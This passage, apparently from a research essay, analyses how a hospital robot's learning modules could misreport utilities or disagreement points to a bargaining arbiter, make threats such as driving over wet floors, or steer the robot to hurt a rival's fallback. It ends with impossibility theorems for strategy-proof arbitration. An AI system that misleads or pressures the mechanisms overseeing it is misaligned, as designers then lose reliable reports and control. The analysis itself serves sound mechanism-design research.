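The hospital robot's modules can also misreport how the day hours compare with the night hours. Suppose module 1 reports r for the day and 1 − r for the night, while module 2 honestly reports 0.25 and 0.75. As long as r is above 0.25, module 1's report puts relatively more weight on the day hours than module 2's does. The Nash solution then gives module 1 all the day hours and a share y of the night hours, where y maximises

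[r + (1 − r)y] × 0.75(1 − y).

The maximum is at y = (1 − 2r)/(2(1 − r)) if r is below one half, and at y = 0 otherwise. If module 1 reports 0.3 and 0.7, it gets two sevenths of the night hours. Its true utility rises to 0.75 + 0.25 × 2/7, or about 0.82, and module 2's falls to 0.75 × 5/7, or about 0.54.

Brânzei, Gkatzelis and Mehta (2016), in *Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents*, describe an equivalence that explains why a module gains by understating the value of its favourite resource: the Nash solution divides resources as a market would if everyone had the same budget. Suppose each module has one token to spend. With honest reports, each resource costs one token and each module buys its favourite. If module 1 instead reports 0.3 for the day hours and 0.7 for the night hours, it lowers the price of the day hours to 0.6 and raises the price of the night hours to 1.4.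 Module 1 can then buy all the day hours and spend its remaining 0.4 on two sevenths of the night hours.

The table gives the modules' true utilities for several reports by module 1, with module 2's in second place.

| Module 1's report (day, night) | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75, 0.25 (true) | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75, 0.75 |
| 0.60, 0.40 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.78, 0.65 |
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.80, 0.60 |
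| 0.40, 0.60 | 0.79, 0.63 | 0.81, 0.56 |
| 0.30, 0.70 | 0.82, 0.54 | 0.83, 0.52 |
| 0.26, 0.74 | 0.83, 0.51 | 0.83, 0.50 |
| 0.20, 0.80 | 0.17, 0.50 | 0.16, 0.52 |

Both rules end up rewarding almost the same misreport, but they differ in how far a module must understate before it gains. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, even a slight understatement helps. Under the Nash solution, understating has no effect until the reported value of the day hours drops from 0.75 to below 0.5. A module that learns by making small random changes and keeping the ones that help would therefore find the misreport quickly under Kalai-Smorodinsky but might never find it under Nash. With other true values, a slight understatement could help an honest module under the Nash solution too.

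Under both rules, module 1 also loses the day hours entirely if it reports less than 0.25 for them, because its report then makes the night hours look like its natural share. Module 1 gains most by reporting values very close to module 2's true values without going past them.

*Nash Equilibria in Fisher Market* (Adsul, Babu and colleagues, 2010) gives a very similar example, in which one buyer values two goods at 10 and 3 and another values them at 3 and 10. If both report honestly, each gets a payoff of 10. If the first buyer instead reports values of 5 and 15, its payoff rises to 11 and the other's falls to about 6.7.

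### When both modules misreport

In the two-resource case, the arbiter does not know how each module ranks the bundles, so Kannai's theorem does not apply and no single report is best against every report the other module might make. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, examined what two parties would do in equilibrium if they could report any concave, increasing utility function. For a class of rules that includes Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's, the equilibrium outcomes include every constrained equal-income competitive allocation. In such an allocation, both parties have the same budget and face the same prices, and each buys the bundle it truly likes best among those it can afford that contain no more of any good than exists. Together, their purchases use up exactly what is available.

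To find these allocations for the hospital robot, suppose both modules report the same values, s for the day and 1 − s for the night, with s from 0.25 to 0.75. These values act as prices. At s = 0.5, each module buys its favourite resource and gets a utility of 0.75, as it would if both were honest. At s = 0.25, which is module 2's true value for the day, module 1 can buy all the day hours and a third of the night hours, so the utilities are 0.83 for module 1 and 0.5 for module 2. At s = 0.75, they are 0.5 and 0.83.

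Adsul and colleagues proved that when two buyers have additive linear valuations, both send the same report in every equilibrium. They also showed that every such equilibrium is efficient, meaning that no other division would make one buyer better off without making the other worse off. Each buyer does best in the equilibrium where both report its rival's true values. So two modules that both misreport may still reach an efficient division, but the theory does not predict which of them will do better.

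An arbiter that receives two identical reports, however, cannot tell which module should have the day hours, because many divisions give the same product of reported utilities. Adsul and colleagues assume that ties go to the division with the highest product of true utilities, which an arbiter that sees only reports cannot calculate. In Sobel's game, the parties also submit proposals for breaking ties. Without such proposals, an arbiter could give each module the wrong hours even when the reports are in equilibrium.

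Kıbrıs showed that if the parties report linear functions, every equilibrium matches a competitive allocation under any efficient rule that leaves nobody below the disagreement point. With more than two parties, the proof also needs each party to prefer any bundle containing some of every good to any bundle that lacks one. A robot's modules may well fail that condition, because a delivery module could do without night hours. Gómez notes that Sobel also found an equilibrium with non-linear reports, and that nobody had characterised the full set of equilibria.

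Sobel's later *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism* extends the main result to any number of parties under a rule that maximises the sum of utilities rescaled to a common range. Every constrained equal-income competitive allocation for the true utilities is again an equilibrium outcome, and under some further conditions these are the only equilibrium outcomes when parties don't randomise their reports. Rules that reward opposite misreports can therefore lead to the same divisions once everyone misreports.

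### How much one module can gain

Under the Nash solution, an honest module 2 keeps at least half of its maximum utility, provided that module 1's report is concave and never rates an outcome below disagreement. Suppose the solution left module 2 with less than half. The arbiter could then switch, with a small probability, to module 2's best outcome. This would raise module 2's utility by a larger percentage than it lowered module 1's reported utility, so the product of the two utilities would rise, and the original outcome could not have been the Nash solution. In the running example, half of the maximum is 0.5, which is where module 1's gains stop.

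Because the honest Nash solution is proportionally fair, moving away from it cannot raise module 1's utility by a larger percentage than it lowers module 2's. Module 2 can lose no more than half, so module 1 can gain no more than 50 per cent. It gains at most 11 per cent in the two-resource example and 22 per cent in the battery example.

The limit on the gain from misreporting is higher with more modules. *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (Aziz, Lederer and Vollen, 2026) showed that under the Nash solution, a participant can at most double its utility by misreporting, even if participants may report any concave, non-negative utility function. The proof works the same way. When one participant changes its report, the product of the others' utilities shrinks by a factor of at most e, about 2.72, so their percentage losses add up to less than 100. Proportional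 fairness again implies that the liar's percentage gain cannot exceed that total. Several participants who misreport together cannot all more than double their utilities either.

Bei, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation*, found the same limit of two when participants can also misreport where one resource ends and another begins. In the hospital robot, a module could then report its own boundaries between busy and quiet hours instead of accepting the designer's division into day and night.

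Participants can gain far more from misreporting under other rules. Aziz and colleagues also studied the egalitarian rule, which makes the worst-off participant as well off as possible, then the second worst-off, and so on. Because every participant's maximum utility in their model is 1, the rule is closely related to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The maximum gain from misreporting under this rule grows in proportion to the number of options. In simulations with randomly generated preferences, at least one participant could gain by misreporting in almost every case under both the Nash solution and the egalitarian rule, but the gains were small under the Nash solution and much larger under the egalitarian rule.

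### Armstrong's argument

Stuart Armstrong's *Lying in negotiations* reaches a much bleaker conclusion about bargaining rules that depend only on the disagreement point and the two parties' utilities. Suppose one party reports honestly and the other knows the honest party's utility function. An outcome is admissible if the rule would have chosen it for the honest party and some possible partner. The liar can get any admissible outcome by reporting that partner's utility function. Armstrong notes that under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, every outcome that is better than disagreement for both parties is admissible, so the liar could take almost everything.

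This is consistent with the guarantee that an honest module keeps half of its maximum, because the two results assume different kinds of report. Suppose module 1 aims for all the day hours and nine tenths of the night hours, which would be worth 0.975 to it and 0.075 to module 2. It cannot get this division by reporting any pair of positive numbers. But if the arbiter lets modules assign any number to any outcome, module 1 can report 1 for this division and −20 for every other, with the parked robot still at 0. Any compromise then appears worse for module 1 than leaving the robot parked, so the Nash solution picks the division it aimed for.

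The premise that any partner is possible is therefore weak when the parties are modules, because the designer decides what form reports take. An arbiter that accepts only two positive numbers rules out the partner module 1 would need to imitate, and it cannot push module 2 below 0.5. However, some outcomes really do set back an objective, as when a delivery trolley leaves tracks on a freshly scrubbed floor, and under this restriction an honest module could not report the harm.

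The misreporting module also needs information about its partner's utilities, but it has no direct access to the partner's reward function. In the running example, the best misreport depends only on the ratio of module 2's two values. Repeated training against the same partner could reveal that ratio, since the cliff marks it clearly.

Uncertainty about the partner's values reduces the gain from misreporting but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose module 2's value for the day hours is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.4, with the rest of its value on the night hours. If module 1 reports just above 0.25, it gets 0.83 half the time and about 0.21 otherwise. If it reports just above 0.4, it gets 0.79 in both cases. It would get 0.75 by reporting honestly. If module 1 knew which partner it faced, it would get 0.83 half the time and 0.79 otherwise, so the uncertainty cuts its average gain by a third. In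 Ecoffet and Lehman's voting experiment, too, concealing the opponent's identity sometimes restored the compromise.

The assumption that the partner is honest fails when both modules learn their reports together. They cannot both freely choose the outcome, so the equilibrium results are the better guide. Armstrong's argument fits a system in which one module has learned its reports and the other sends fixed, accurate ones. The second module might be an older component that the designer has stopped training.

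Having many admissible outcomes need not do harm, even where all the premises hold. Armstrong's exception is random dictatorship, under which a party gains nothing by lying about its favourite outcome. Armstrong also suggests remedies, including dealing with many partners at once, so that no single false report exploits them all, and inspecting the other party's code or history to discover its real utilities. A designer with full access to the modules should find inspection easier than a human negotiator would.

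### How much mutual misreporting destroys

The loss is modest when two modules divide resources under the Nash solution. In the running example, the worst equilibrium gives them 0.83 and 0.5 instead of 0.75 each, which lowers the sum from 1.5 to 1.33. The outcome is still efficient in the sense used above.

With three participants, misreporting can lead to an equilibrium that is worse for one participant than another equilibrium and no better for the rest. Adsul and colleagues describe two buyers who have the same true tastes, but each reports almost no interest in a different one of two goods. A third buyer, with twice the budget of either, also misreports. The third buyer's payoff is 6.75 in the resulting equilibrium but 7.5 in another, which leaves the other two buyers' payoffs unchanged.

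Brânzei and colleagues measured the damage from misreporting, for any number of participants, by comparing the highest possible geometric mean of utilities, which the Nash solution achieves, with the geometric mean in the worst equilibrium. With additive linear valuations, misreporting divides the mean by at most 2, and by about 1.44 in the worst example they found. In that example, about 37 per cent of the participants value only one resource each. Most of the others face no real competition for their favourite resource, so they report little interest in it, buy it for little, and spend nearly all their budgets on the resources that the first group depends on. They gain almost nothing from this, but the first group keeps only about 37 per cent of its utility.

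The losses are much greater if participants need resources in fixed proportions, as a delivery module might need the robot's wheels and arm together. The worst-case factor then equals the number of participants. A different arbiter has each participant divide a budget directly among the resources and hands out each resource in proportion to spending. With this arbiter, the designer can make the equilibrium loss for fixed proportions as small as they like. Brânzei and colleagues suggest that this works because participants can affect the price of a resource only by spending on it.

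Misreporting does less harm in large markets for many kinds of preference. *Large Market Games with Near Optimal Efficiency* (2015) proves a bound on the loss that approaches zero as each participant becomes small compared with the market, though not for goods needed in fixed proportions. A robot with two or three modules is a very small market, and each module is a large part of it.

So far the modules have only divided things between them, but they may also need something that benefits both, such as an up-to-date map of the building. Suppose an hour of mapping is worth 0.8 hours of work to each module. Together they value it at 1.6 hours, so the robot should make the map. But each module does better if the other gives up the time, so both understate their interest instead of exaggerating it. If each reports a value of 0.1, the map isn't made and they lose the entire benefit of cooperating.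 Neither can gain by changing its report alone, because to get the map made it would have to report 0.9 and give up at least 0.9 hours for something worth 0.8. Kıbrıs shows that equilibria of this kind exist under efficient bargaining rules that leave nobody below the disagreement point, including the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions.

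## Exaggerated disagreement points

A module can also misreport how well it would do without a bargain. If the hospital robot's delivery module reports that it would do almost as well with no bargain, a bargaining rule has to give it more hours to make agreement worthwhile.

Exaggerating a disagreement point can hurt an honest partner more than exaggerating utilities can. Under the Nash solution, an honest module is guaranteed half its maximum utility only if its partner reports no outcome as worse than disagreement. When the partner overstates its disagreement value, it reports many outcomes as worse than disagreement, so the guarantee fails.

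### Fallbacks and how modules can shift them

The designer has to choose a fallback, which is what the robot does when the arbiter finds no bargain. The disagreement point consists of each module's utility for that fallback.

| Fallback | How a designer could measure its value | How a module could shift it |
|---|---|---|
| A default action, such as continuing the current task | Logs of earlier runs | Get a favourable task under way before bargaining starts |
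| A null action, such as parking | A simulation or a short trial | Leave the robot where parking hurts the rival |
| A module drawn by lot | A simulation of each module's favourite plan | Name a favourite that is bad for the rival |
| Each module acting alone | A trial run for each module | Name a solo plan that harms the rival |

If the arbiter asks each module for its disagreement value, the module can inflate the number in all four cases. Fixing the disagreement outcome does not prevent this. In the game that Kıbrıs analyses, each party keeps a known endowment if talks fail, but the arbiter values that endowment using the utility function the party declares.

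If a module is drawn at random to choose the plan, it has no reason to misreport its favourite, but it may have one when the draw is only the fallback if bargaining fails. Suppose two plans are worth the same to module 1, but one is worth 0.4 less to module 2 because it leaves tracks on the clean floor. If module 1 names the messy plan as its favourite, it lowers module 2's disagreement value by 0.2, since module 1 is drawn half the time, and loses nothing itself.

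"Acting alone" also needs a definition. If it meant having the whole robot, each module would get a utility of 1, and no division of the hours could give both modules that much. A usable definition gives each module a share of the robot's time, such as half of the day hours and half of the night hours, which is worth 0.5 to each.

### What a higher claim is worth

Suppose the two jobs share one battery charge again, and every unit of charge is worth the same to a module. Module 1 gets a share x and module 2 gets 1 − x. They claim disagreement values d₁ and d₂, which add up to no more than 1. The Nash solution maximises

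(x − d₁)(1 − x − d₂).

The product is largest where the two gains are equal, x − d₁ = 1 − x − d₂, which gives

x = (1 + d₁ − d₂)/2.

Each module gets its claim plus half of what remains after both claims are met. If module 1 raises its claim by 0.1, its share rises by 0.05 and module 2's share falls by the same amount.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the same split. Module 1 can get at most 1 − d₂ if module 2 still receives its claim, so module 1's largest possible gain is 1 − d₂ − d₁. Module 2's largest possible gain is the same. The solution gives each module the same fraction of its largest possible gain, so their gains are equal and the formula for x follows as before.

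Suppose that without a bargain the robot would drive back and forth between the jobs and waste most of its charge, leaving each module with 0.2 of the battery. If both modules report this honestly, each gets half the battery. If module 1 instead claims that it would have 0.6 without a bargain, it gets 0.7. If it claims 0.8, it gets 0.8, and module 2 ends up no better off than without a bargain.

When there are two resources, a small exaggeration does not always benefit the module that makes it. With the day and night hours and a true disagreement point of (0, 0), the Nash solution still gives each module a utility of 0.75 if module 1 claims a disagreement utility of up to 0.5. If it claims 0.9, however, module 1 gets 0.95 and module 2 only 0.15. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, smaller claims also help module 1. For example, a claim of 0.3 gives module 1 a utility of 0.79 and module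 2 a utility of 0.63.

### When both modules exaggerate

In the battery example, let the modules' true disagreement values be t₁ and t₂. If the claims add up to more than 1, no division satisfies both, so the arbiter uses the fallback and the modules get t₁ and t₂.

If module 2's claim d₂ is fixed, module 1's share grows with its own claim d₁ until d₁ reaches 1 − d₂. At that point nothing is left over, and module 1 gets exactly what it claims. If it claims more, bargaining breaks down and its utility drops to t₁. Its best reply is therefore to claim 1 − d₂, as long as that is more than t₁.

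The same reasoning applies to module 2, so each module is making its best reply when the claims add up to exactly 1 and both modules get at least their true disagreement values. With true values of 0.2, any split from 20:80 to 80:20 is an equilibrium. Breakdown is also an equilibrium if both modules claim more than 0.8, because neither can restore agreement by lowering its own claim without accepting less than the 0.2 it gets from disagreement.

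This is very close to the demand game in Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), in which each party demands a payoff. Both get what they demand if the demands are compatible, and otherwise they get their disagreement payoffs. The two games have the same equilibria with agreement, because when the claims leave nothing over, each party gets what it claims and would cause breakdown by claiming more, as with a demand. When the claims leave something over, the arbiter divides it, so raising a claim by one unit raises the party's payoff by half a unit instead of a whole one.

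*Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) explains how Nash chose among the many equilibria. He perturbed the set of feasible payoffs slightly and let the perturbation shrink to zero, and only the Nash bargaining solution remained in the limit.

A similar argument works for claims. Suppose the modules are not quite sure how much charge there is, so that the probability of agreement, p, falls smoothly as the total of the claims approaches 1. Module 1 then maximises t₁ + (x − t₁)p. A slightly higher claim increases x by half the amount but also puts the whole gain, x − t₁, at greater risk. Setting the derivative to zero gives

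p/2 + (x − t₁)p′ = 0,

where p′ is the rate at which p changes with the total claim. Module 2's condition is the same with 1 − x − t₂ in place of x − t₁. Both can hold only if the two gains are equal, so x = (1 + t₁ − t₂)/2, the split that honest claims would have produced. Both modules still exaggerate, but their exaggerations cancel out. If the uncertainty is small, so is the risk of breakdown at this equilibrium.

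The two exaggerations cancel because the module that gains more from agreement has more to lose from breakdown, so it stops raising its claim sooner. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) bases a bargaining model on this risk of breakdown. Each party chooses how tough to be, and more toughness always makes breakdown more likely. An even split is the only equilibrium, though a more risk-averse party gets less.

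Modules in training vary their reports at random, so each is slightly uncertain about what its partner will claim. This might push them towards the honest split, though some bargains would fail in the process. But two modules that both start with very high claims may never reach agreement, because a small reduction by either one doesn't change the outcome. No experiment with trained modules seems to have tested this.

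### Real threats

A module can also improve its position by making the fallback worse for its rival and then reporting that fallback truthfully. Nash's 1953 paper models this case in two stages. First, each party independently commits to an action it will take if bargaining fails, and the two actions determine the disagreement point. Then the parties receive the Nash bargaining solution relative to that point.

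In the battery example, module 1's share depends on d₁ − d₂, so it gains from any threat that would hurt module 2 more than itself. Suppose that if bargaining fails, module 1 can either make ordinary deliveries, which leaves each module with 0.2, or drive over the wet floors all day, which leaves module 1 with 0.1 and module 2 with nothing. Committing to the wet floors raises module 1's share from 0.5 to 0.55. The robot never has to drive over them, because the modules reach a bargain. An inspector checking module 1's disagreement value would find no exaggeration, because the report is honest and the value has fallen from 0.2 to 0.1.

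False claims about disagreement points lead to many possible divisions, but Nash showed that all equilibria of his threat game give the same payoffs. The bargain in that game is always efficient, so whatever one party gains by a better threat, the other loses.

The theory depends on modules being committed to their threats. Once bargaining has failed, module 1 does better by making ordinary deliveries, which give it 0.2, so its threat is credible only if something makes it follow through. A module whose policy has stopped changing could be committed in this way. An arbiter would also create the commitment if it asked each module for a fallback action and then carried it out, but a designer can easily avoid building such an arbiter.

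Threats can also matter when the parties keep acting while they negotiate. Abreu and Pearce study two bargainers who play a game in every period until they sign a binding contract. Each bargainer has a small chance of being a type that follows a fixed strategy. As that chance shrinks, each bargainer can secure almost exactly its payoff in Nash's threat model by always demanding that payoff and carrying out the threat until the other side gives in. Without binding contracts, many other outcomes are possible. An arbiter can enforce contracts inside a machine, so the result may be more relevant to modules than to countries.

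A module that controls the robot between bargains can change the fallback without announcing anything. Suppose the robot parks wherever it is if bargaining fails. If the delivery module ends every run in front of the cupboard that holds the scrubbing brushes, the scrubbing module loses more when a bargain fails, and the delivery module gains half of that extra loss in the next division of the battery. Ecoffet and Lehman mention a similar tactic for using up a rival's voting budget. Steering the robot this way benefits the delivery module only if training credits it with the results of later bargains and the gain is larger than the loss from the detour.

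### Which fallback is right

Researchers who use bargaining to model moral uncertainty disagree about what the fallback should be, and the choice can change the outcome a great deal even when the modules report truthfully. Suppose two modules are dividing a battery's charge, and module 1's utility is the square root of its share, while module 2's equals its share. If the fallback is a dead battery, the Nash solution gives module 1 a third of the charge. If it is a coin toss for the whole battery, module 1 gets about 37 per cent. If each module can fall back on its own half, module 1 gets half.

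Greaves and Cotton-Barratt judge a fallback by whether it leads to sensible decisions. One of their examples is a charity administrator who is torn between two versions of utilitarianism, one that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans:

| Grant | All creatures | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
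| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Nobody would fund the rat experiment, but if the disagreement point is the worst available utility for each theory, the experiment lowers that value from 10 to −50 for the theory that gives weight to rats. With equal credence in both theories, the Nash solution then switches from eradicating the disease to cash transfers, which that theory ranks lower. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest taking the worst utility among efficient options only, which would exclude the experiment. In a machine where modules can propose plans, taking the worst utility among all options would reward a module for proposing a plan that its rival ranks very low.

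A low weight does not necessarily stop a module from getting its way when the others face a bad fallback. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive the condition under which a theory with very low credence gets its way completely. Suppose there are two options, each theory rates its favourite at 1 and the other at 0, and the minority theory has a credence of 1 per cent. If the minority theory's disagreement value is 0 and the majority theory's is below −99, the weighted Nash solution picks the minority's favourite, because the majority theory would accept almost anything to avoid the fallback.

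Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, propose that each theory should own a share of the person's resources in proportion to its credence. The fallback is that each theory spends its own share as it thinks best. They illustrate this with a donor who is equally unsure whether creating happy people is good or gravely wrong. One theory would fund a fertility programme and the other a contraception programme. If f, c and m are the fractions of the money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria nets, the utilities are

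u₁ = 10f − 10c + 3m

u₂ = −10f + 10c + 3m

When each theory spends its half of the money alone, the programmes cancel out and both theories get zero. The Nash solution puts all the money into malaria nets, which gives each theory 3.

When the choice is not about dividing money, Kaczmarek and colleagues instead use a lottery between the theories if they cannot agree. In their example, floodwater is about to drown ten giraffes in one mineshaft and twenty canaries in another. Blocking one shaft saves all the animals in it and none in the other, while blocking neither saves more than half of each group. A theory that values all the animals equally rates a coin toss between the shafts at 15 and blocking neither at 16. A theory that values a canary at a quarter of a giraffe rates them at 7.5 and 8. Both theories prefer to block neither shaft, but they gain so little over the coin toss that a small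 exaggeration can prevent agreement. If the first theory claimed that the coin toss was worth 17, no plan, even a randomised one, could give it at least 17 and the second theory at least 7.5, so the coin toss would decide.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates negotiate and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Even a large majority therefore has a reason to make concessions, because every vote for an option it dreads raises that option's chance of winning. In their dinner example, 40 of 100 delegates want pork pie, but the others object strongly to pork, and some object to clams. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on lentil curry, which few delegates would pick first but none strongly opposes.

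They argue that this procedure discourages votes for extreme options. It may also reward extreme opening positions. Suppose one theory's delegates, 10 per cent of the total, threaten to vote for an option that is 1 point worse for them than their favourite but 100 points worse for the majority. If they carried out the threat, the minority would lose 0.1 points on average and the majority would lose 10. If the minority can commit to the threat, as in Nash's model, the majority should concede more.

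To avoid the risk that an option with very few votes wins the lottery, Newberry and Ord have the delegates bargain in the belief that a lottery will decide, when in fact the option with the most votes wins. They acknowledge that real politicians would notice this over time, but stipulate that the imaginary delegates do not. They suggest that the same move could eliminate strategic misreporting. However, a designer cannot simply stipulate that a trained module will not learn something. If the rewards in training come from the real rule, a module with more than half the votes will learn that it always wins and has no need to compromise.

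### A fallback the designer computes

The designer can measure the disagreement point instead of asking the modules for it, by simulating the fallback and adding up the reward each module would collect. This removes false claims about the fallback, but only if the designer measures utilities on the same scale the modules use in their reports.

Suppose the designer correctly measures a disagreement value of 0.2 for each module in the battery example, and the modules then report their utilities for every share. If module 1 halves all its reported utilities, the arbiter maximises

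(0.5x − 0.2)(0.8 − x)

and gives module 1 a share of 0.6 instead of 0.5. Normally a change of scale has no effect on the Nash solution, but here the disagreement value stays at 0.2, which now looks like the value of two fifths of the battery. Understating every utility has the same effect as exaggerating the fallback.

The designer can close this gap by also measuring a second outcome, such as a full charge for each module. The two measurements fix the zero point and the unit of each utility function, so a module can misreport only its utilities for other outcomes. As Armstrong points out in *Lying in negotiations*, an objective disagreement point does not prevent lies about utilities.

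Measurement also doesn't stop a module from making real threats. If the delivery module has parked the robot in front of the brush cupboard, an accurate simulation will give scrubbing a low disagreement value, which favours delivery. The designer could instead measure the fallback once, at the start of each shift, before either module can move the robot, but that measurement can go out of date. If the battery later drops to 30 per cent, the original values of 0.2 and 0.2 add up to more than the remaining charge, and no bargain is possible.

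A simpler choice is a fallback whose value hardly depends on what the modules have done, such as returning to the charging dock and staying there. Both modules then get zero regardless of where they have left the robot, so neither has much to gain from steering it, and the designer has little to measure. But this fallback ignores what each module could have achieved with a fair share of the robot. In the battery example with diminishing returns, it leaves module 1 with a third of the charge, whereas a right to half the charge would have guaranteed it that much.

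## Impossibility theorems for arbitration without payments

The weighted sum and both bargaining solutions can reward a module for misreporting. Several theorems limit the prospects for a better rule by showing that no possible rule has every property on a short list. How far these theorems apply to a machine depends on their premises, several of which economists chose with people in mind.

Most of these theorems concern a choice among separate options, so suppose the hospital robot has to pick one of three plans for the next hour: only deliver, only scrub, or make a mixed round in which it scrubs the corridors it drives through while delivering.

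### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1950 is not about lying. It takes for granted that the arbiter knows how each module ranks the options, and asks whether the arbiter can combine those rankings into one overall ranking. The usual version asks for four properties:

- The rule works for every combination of rankings.
- If all modules rank A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how each module orders A and B.
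- No module is a dictator, whose preference for one option over another always prevails whatever the others prefer.

With at least two modules and three options, no rule has all four. Garrido-Merchán points out that the second property comes from a later edition of Arrow's book. The 1950 paper required instead that an option never drop in the overall ranking because a module ranks it higher, and that the rule not fix the order of any two options in advance. The third property, called independence of irrelevant alternatives, differs from Nash's condition of the same name.

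The argument is short for two modules. Suppose module 1 prefers A to B, module 2 prefers B to A, and the overall ranking puts A above B or level with it. Now let module 1 rank the options in the order A, B, C, and let module 2 put B first. Both prefer B to C, so B is above C overall, and so is A. This holds however module 2 orders A and C, so by independence A beats C whenever module 1 prefers A to C. Repeating the step with other options shows that module 1's preference decides every pair, which makes it a dictator. If the overall ranking had put B above A, the same argument would have made module 2 the dictator.

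An arbiter needs only one action, not a full ranking, but *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a similar impossibility theorem holds for rules that only pick a winner.

### Arrow's theorem for modules

Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, brought this kind of result to reinforcement learning. They argued that modules in realistic problems often have conflicting goals, and used social choice theory to show that arbitration methods designed for modules with a shared goal cannot be fully satisfactory there. Simpkins and Isbell list the five conditions:

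- **Universality:** the arbiter can handle any set of modules.
- **Unanimity:** if every module prefers an action, the arbiter selects it.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** whether another action is available makes no difference to how A and B compare.
- **Scale invariance:** multiplying one module's Q-values by a positive number does not change the choice.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no module always gets its way.

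With three or more actions, no arbiter meets all five.

Scale invariance is on the list because mismatched scales cause trouble for a summing arbiter. In an example from *Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language* (Simpkins, 2017), multiplying the rewards of a rabbit's food module by ten makes the rabbit walk into a wolf standing between it and its food.

Beyond the listed conditions, the theorem requires that the choice stay the same when a module adds a constant to all its Q-values. Without this requirement, if all Q-values were positive, an arbiter could satisfy the other conditions by ranking actions by the product of the modules' Q-values. The Nash solution also uses a product, but it multiplies the modules' gains from the disagreement point. Its comparison of A and B therefore depends on a third outcome, which violates independence.

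A designer who writes all the modules may not need scale invariance, because once they fix an exchange rate between the objectives, a weighted sum meets the other four conditions. Scale invariance matters most to someone who wants to combine modules by different programmers without adjusting them.

Bhat and colleagues proposed giving up non-dictatorship instead. They treated arbitration as a scheduling problem in which the programmer states the trade-offs explicitly, and built the idea into a programming language called A2BL. A "benevolent dictator", a module with authority over the rest, makes the choice, but they did not specify how. Simpkins and Isbell later supplied a method in which the arbiter learns from a separate reward. Their arbiter can only hand control to one module, which then takes the action it ranks highest, so the arbiter can choose the mixed round for the hospital robot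 only if some module ranks that round first.

### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Independence also connects Arrow's theorem with misreporting. Suppose the arbiter picks the top option in its overall ranking, and honest reports lead to A although module 1 prefers B. To get B, module 1 would have to reverse the overall order of A and B. Under independence, it could do that only by changing how it ranks A against B, and it already ranks B above A. So a rule would be safe from misreports if it satisfied independence and never lowered an option because a module ranked it higher, but by Arrow's theorem only dictatorships have that protection.

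Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that dropping independence does not help. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, gives an exact statement. Take any rule that picks a single option from the reported rankings without using chance. Then at least one of the following is true:

- Some module can gain by misreporting in some situation.
- One module always gets its favourite among the possible outcomes.
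- The rule has at most two possible outcomes.

For two modules and three options, the proof starts from reports that lead to some option X. If one module changes its report to rank X first, the outcome must still be X, because otherwise a module that truly ranked X first would gain by sending the old report. For the same reason, the outcome stays X when the other module then ranks X first too. A strategy-proof rule therefore always picks X when both modules rank it first.

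Let module 1 rank A, B, C and module 2 rank B, A, C. The outcome cannot be C, because module 2 could then get A by ranking it first. Suppose it is A. Then no report by module 2 can produce B while module 1 sends this ranking, since module 2 would send that report. If module 2's true ranking is instead B, C, A, the outcome still cannot be B. Nor can it be C, because module 1 could then get B by ranking it first. So the outcome is A, module 2's last choice, and no report by module 2 can change it.

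Module 1 can therefore always get A. The same argument applied to B and C shows that one of the modules can always get another option. It cannot be module 2, because the rule would have to choose both options whenever module 1 ranked A first and module 2 ranked the other option first. So module 1 gets whatever it ranks first.

Asking for more detailed reports does not avoid the problem. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, derived the result from a more general theorem about games, and Electowiki's *Gibbard's theorem* explains that this theorem also covers procedures in which voters give grades. It therefore applies to an arbiter that reads Q-values or points instead of rankings.

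### Rules that use lotteries

Random dictatorship is strategy-proof and gives every module a chance, so lotteries offer a way out, but a narrow one. Gibbard (1977) considered rules that use the reported rankings to set each option's probability, and required that an honest ranking maximize a module's expected utility for any utilities consistent with that ranking. He proved that every such rule is a lottery over rules in which only one module's report matters and rules in which only two fixed options can win.

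An arbiter could, for example, pick two plans at random and hold a majority vote between them. A module cannot gain by misreporting, because a misreport can change the result only by swinging the vote to the plan the module likes less. But both plans may be ones that every module dislikes. If there are at least three plans and the arbiter must never choose one when all modules prefer another, the only strategy-proof rules are random dictatorships, possibly with unequal odds.

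Part of the reason is that swapping two neighbouring options in a report can only move probability between those two. If swapping its top two options raised their combined probability, a module that was almost indifferent between them but disliked everything else would swap them dishonestly. Similar arguments apply further down the ranking, and Gibbard's proof builds the full result from these small shifts in probability.

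Aanund Hylland showed in 1980 that it does not help to let modules report their utilities, even though utilities, unlike rankings, include how much better one option is than another. Börgers and Smith (2014), in *Robust mechanism design and dominant strategy voting rules*, state the theorem for three or more options. Suppose every module has a best report for each possible utility function, whatever the others send. Suppose also that an option is certain to win if all modules rank it first and certain to lose if all rank it last. Then the rule is a random dictatorship with fixed odds, so the arbiter cannot use what the modules report about how good a compromise is.

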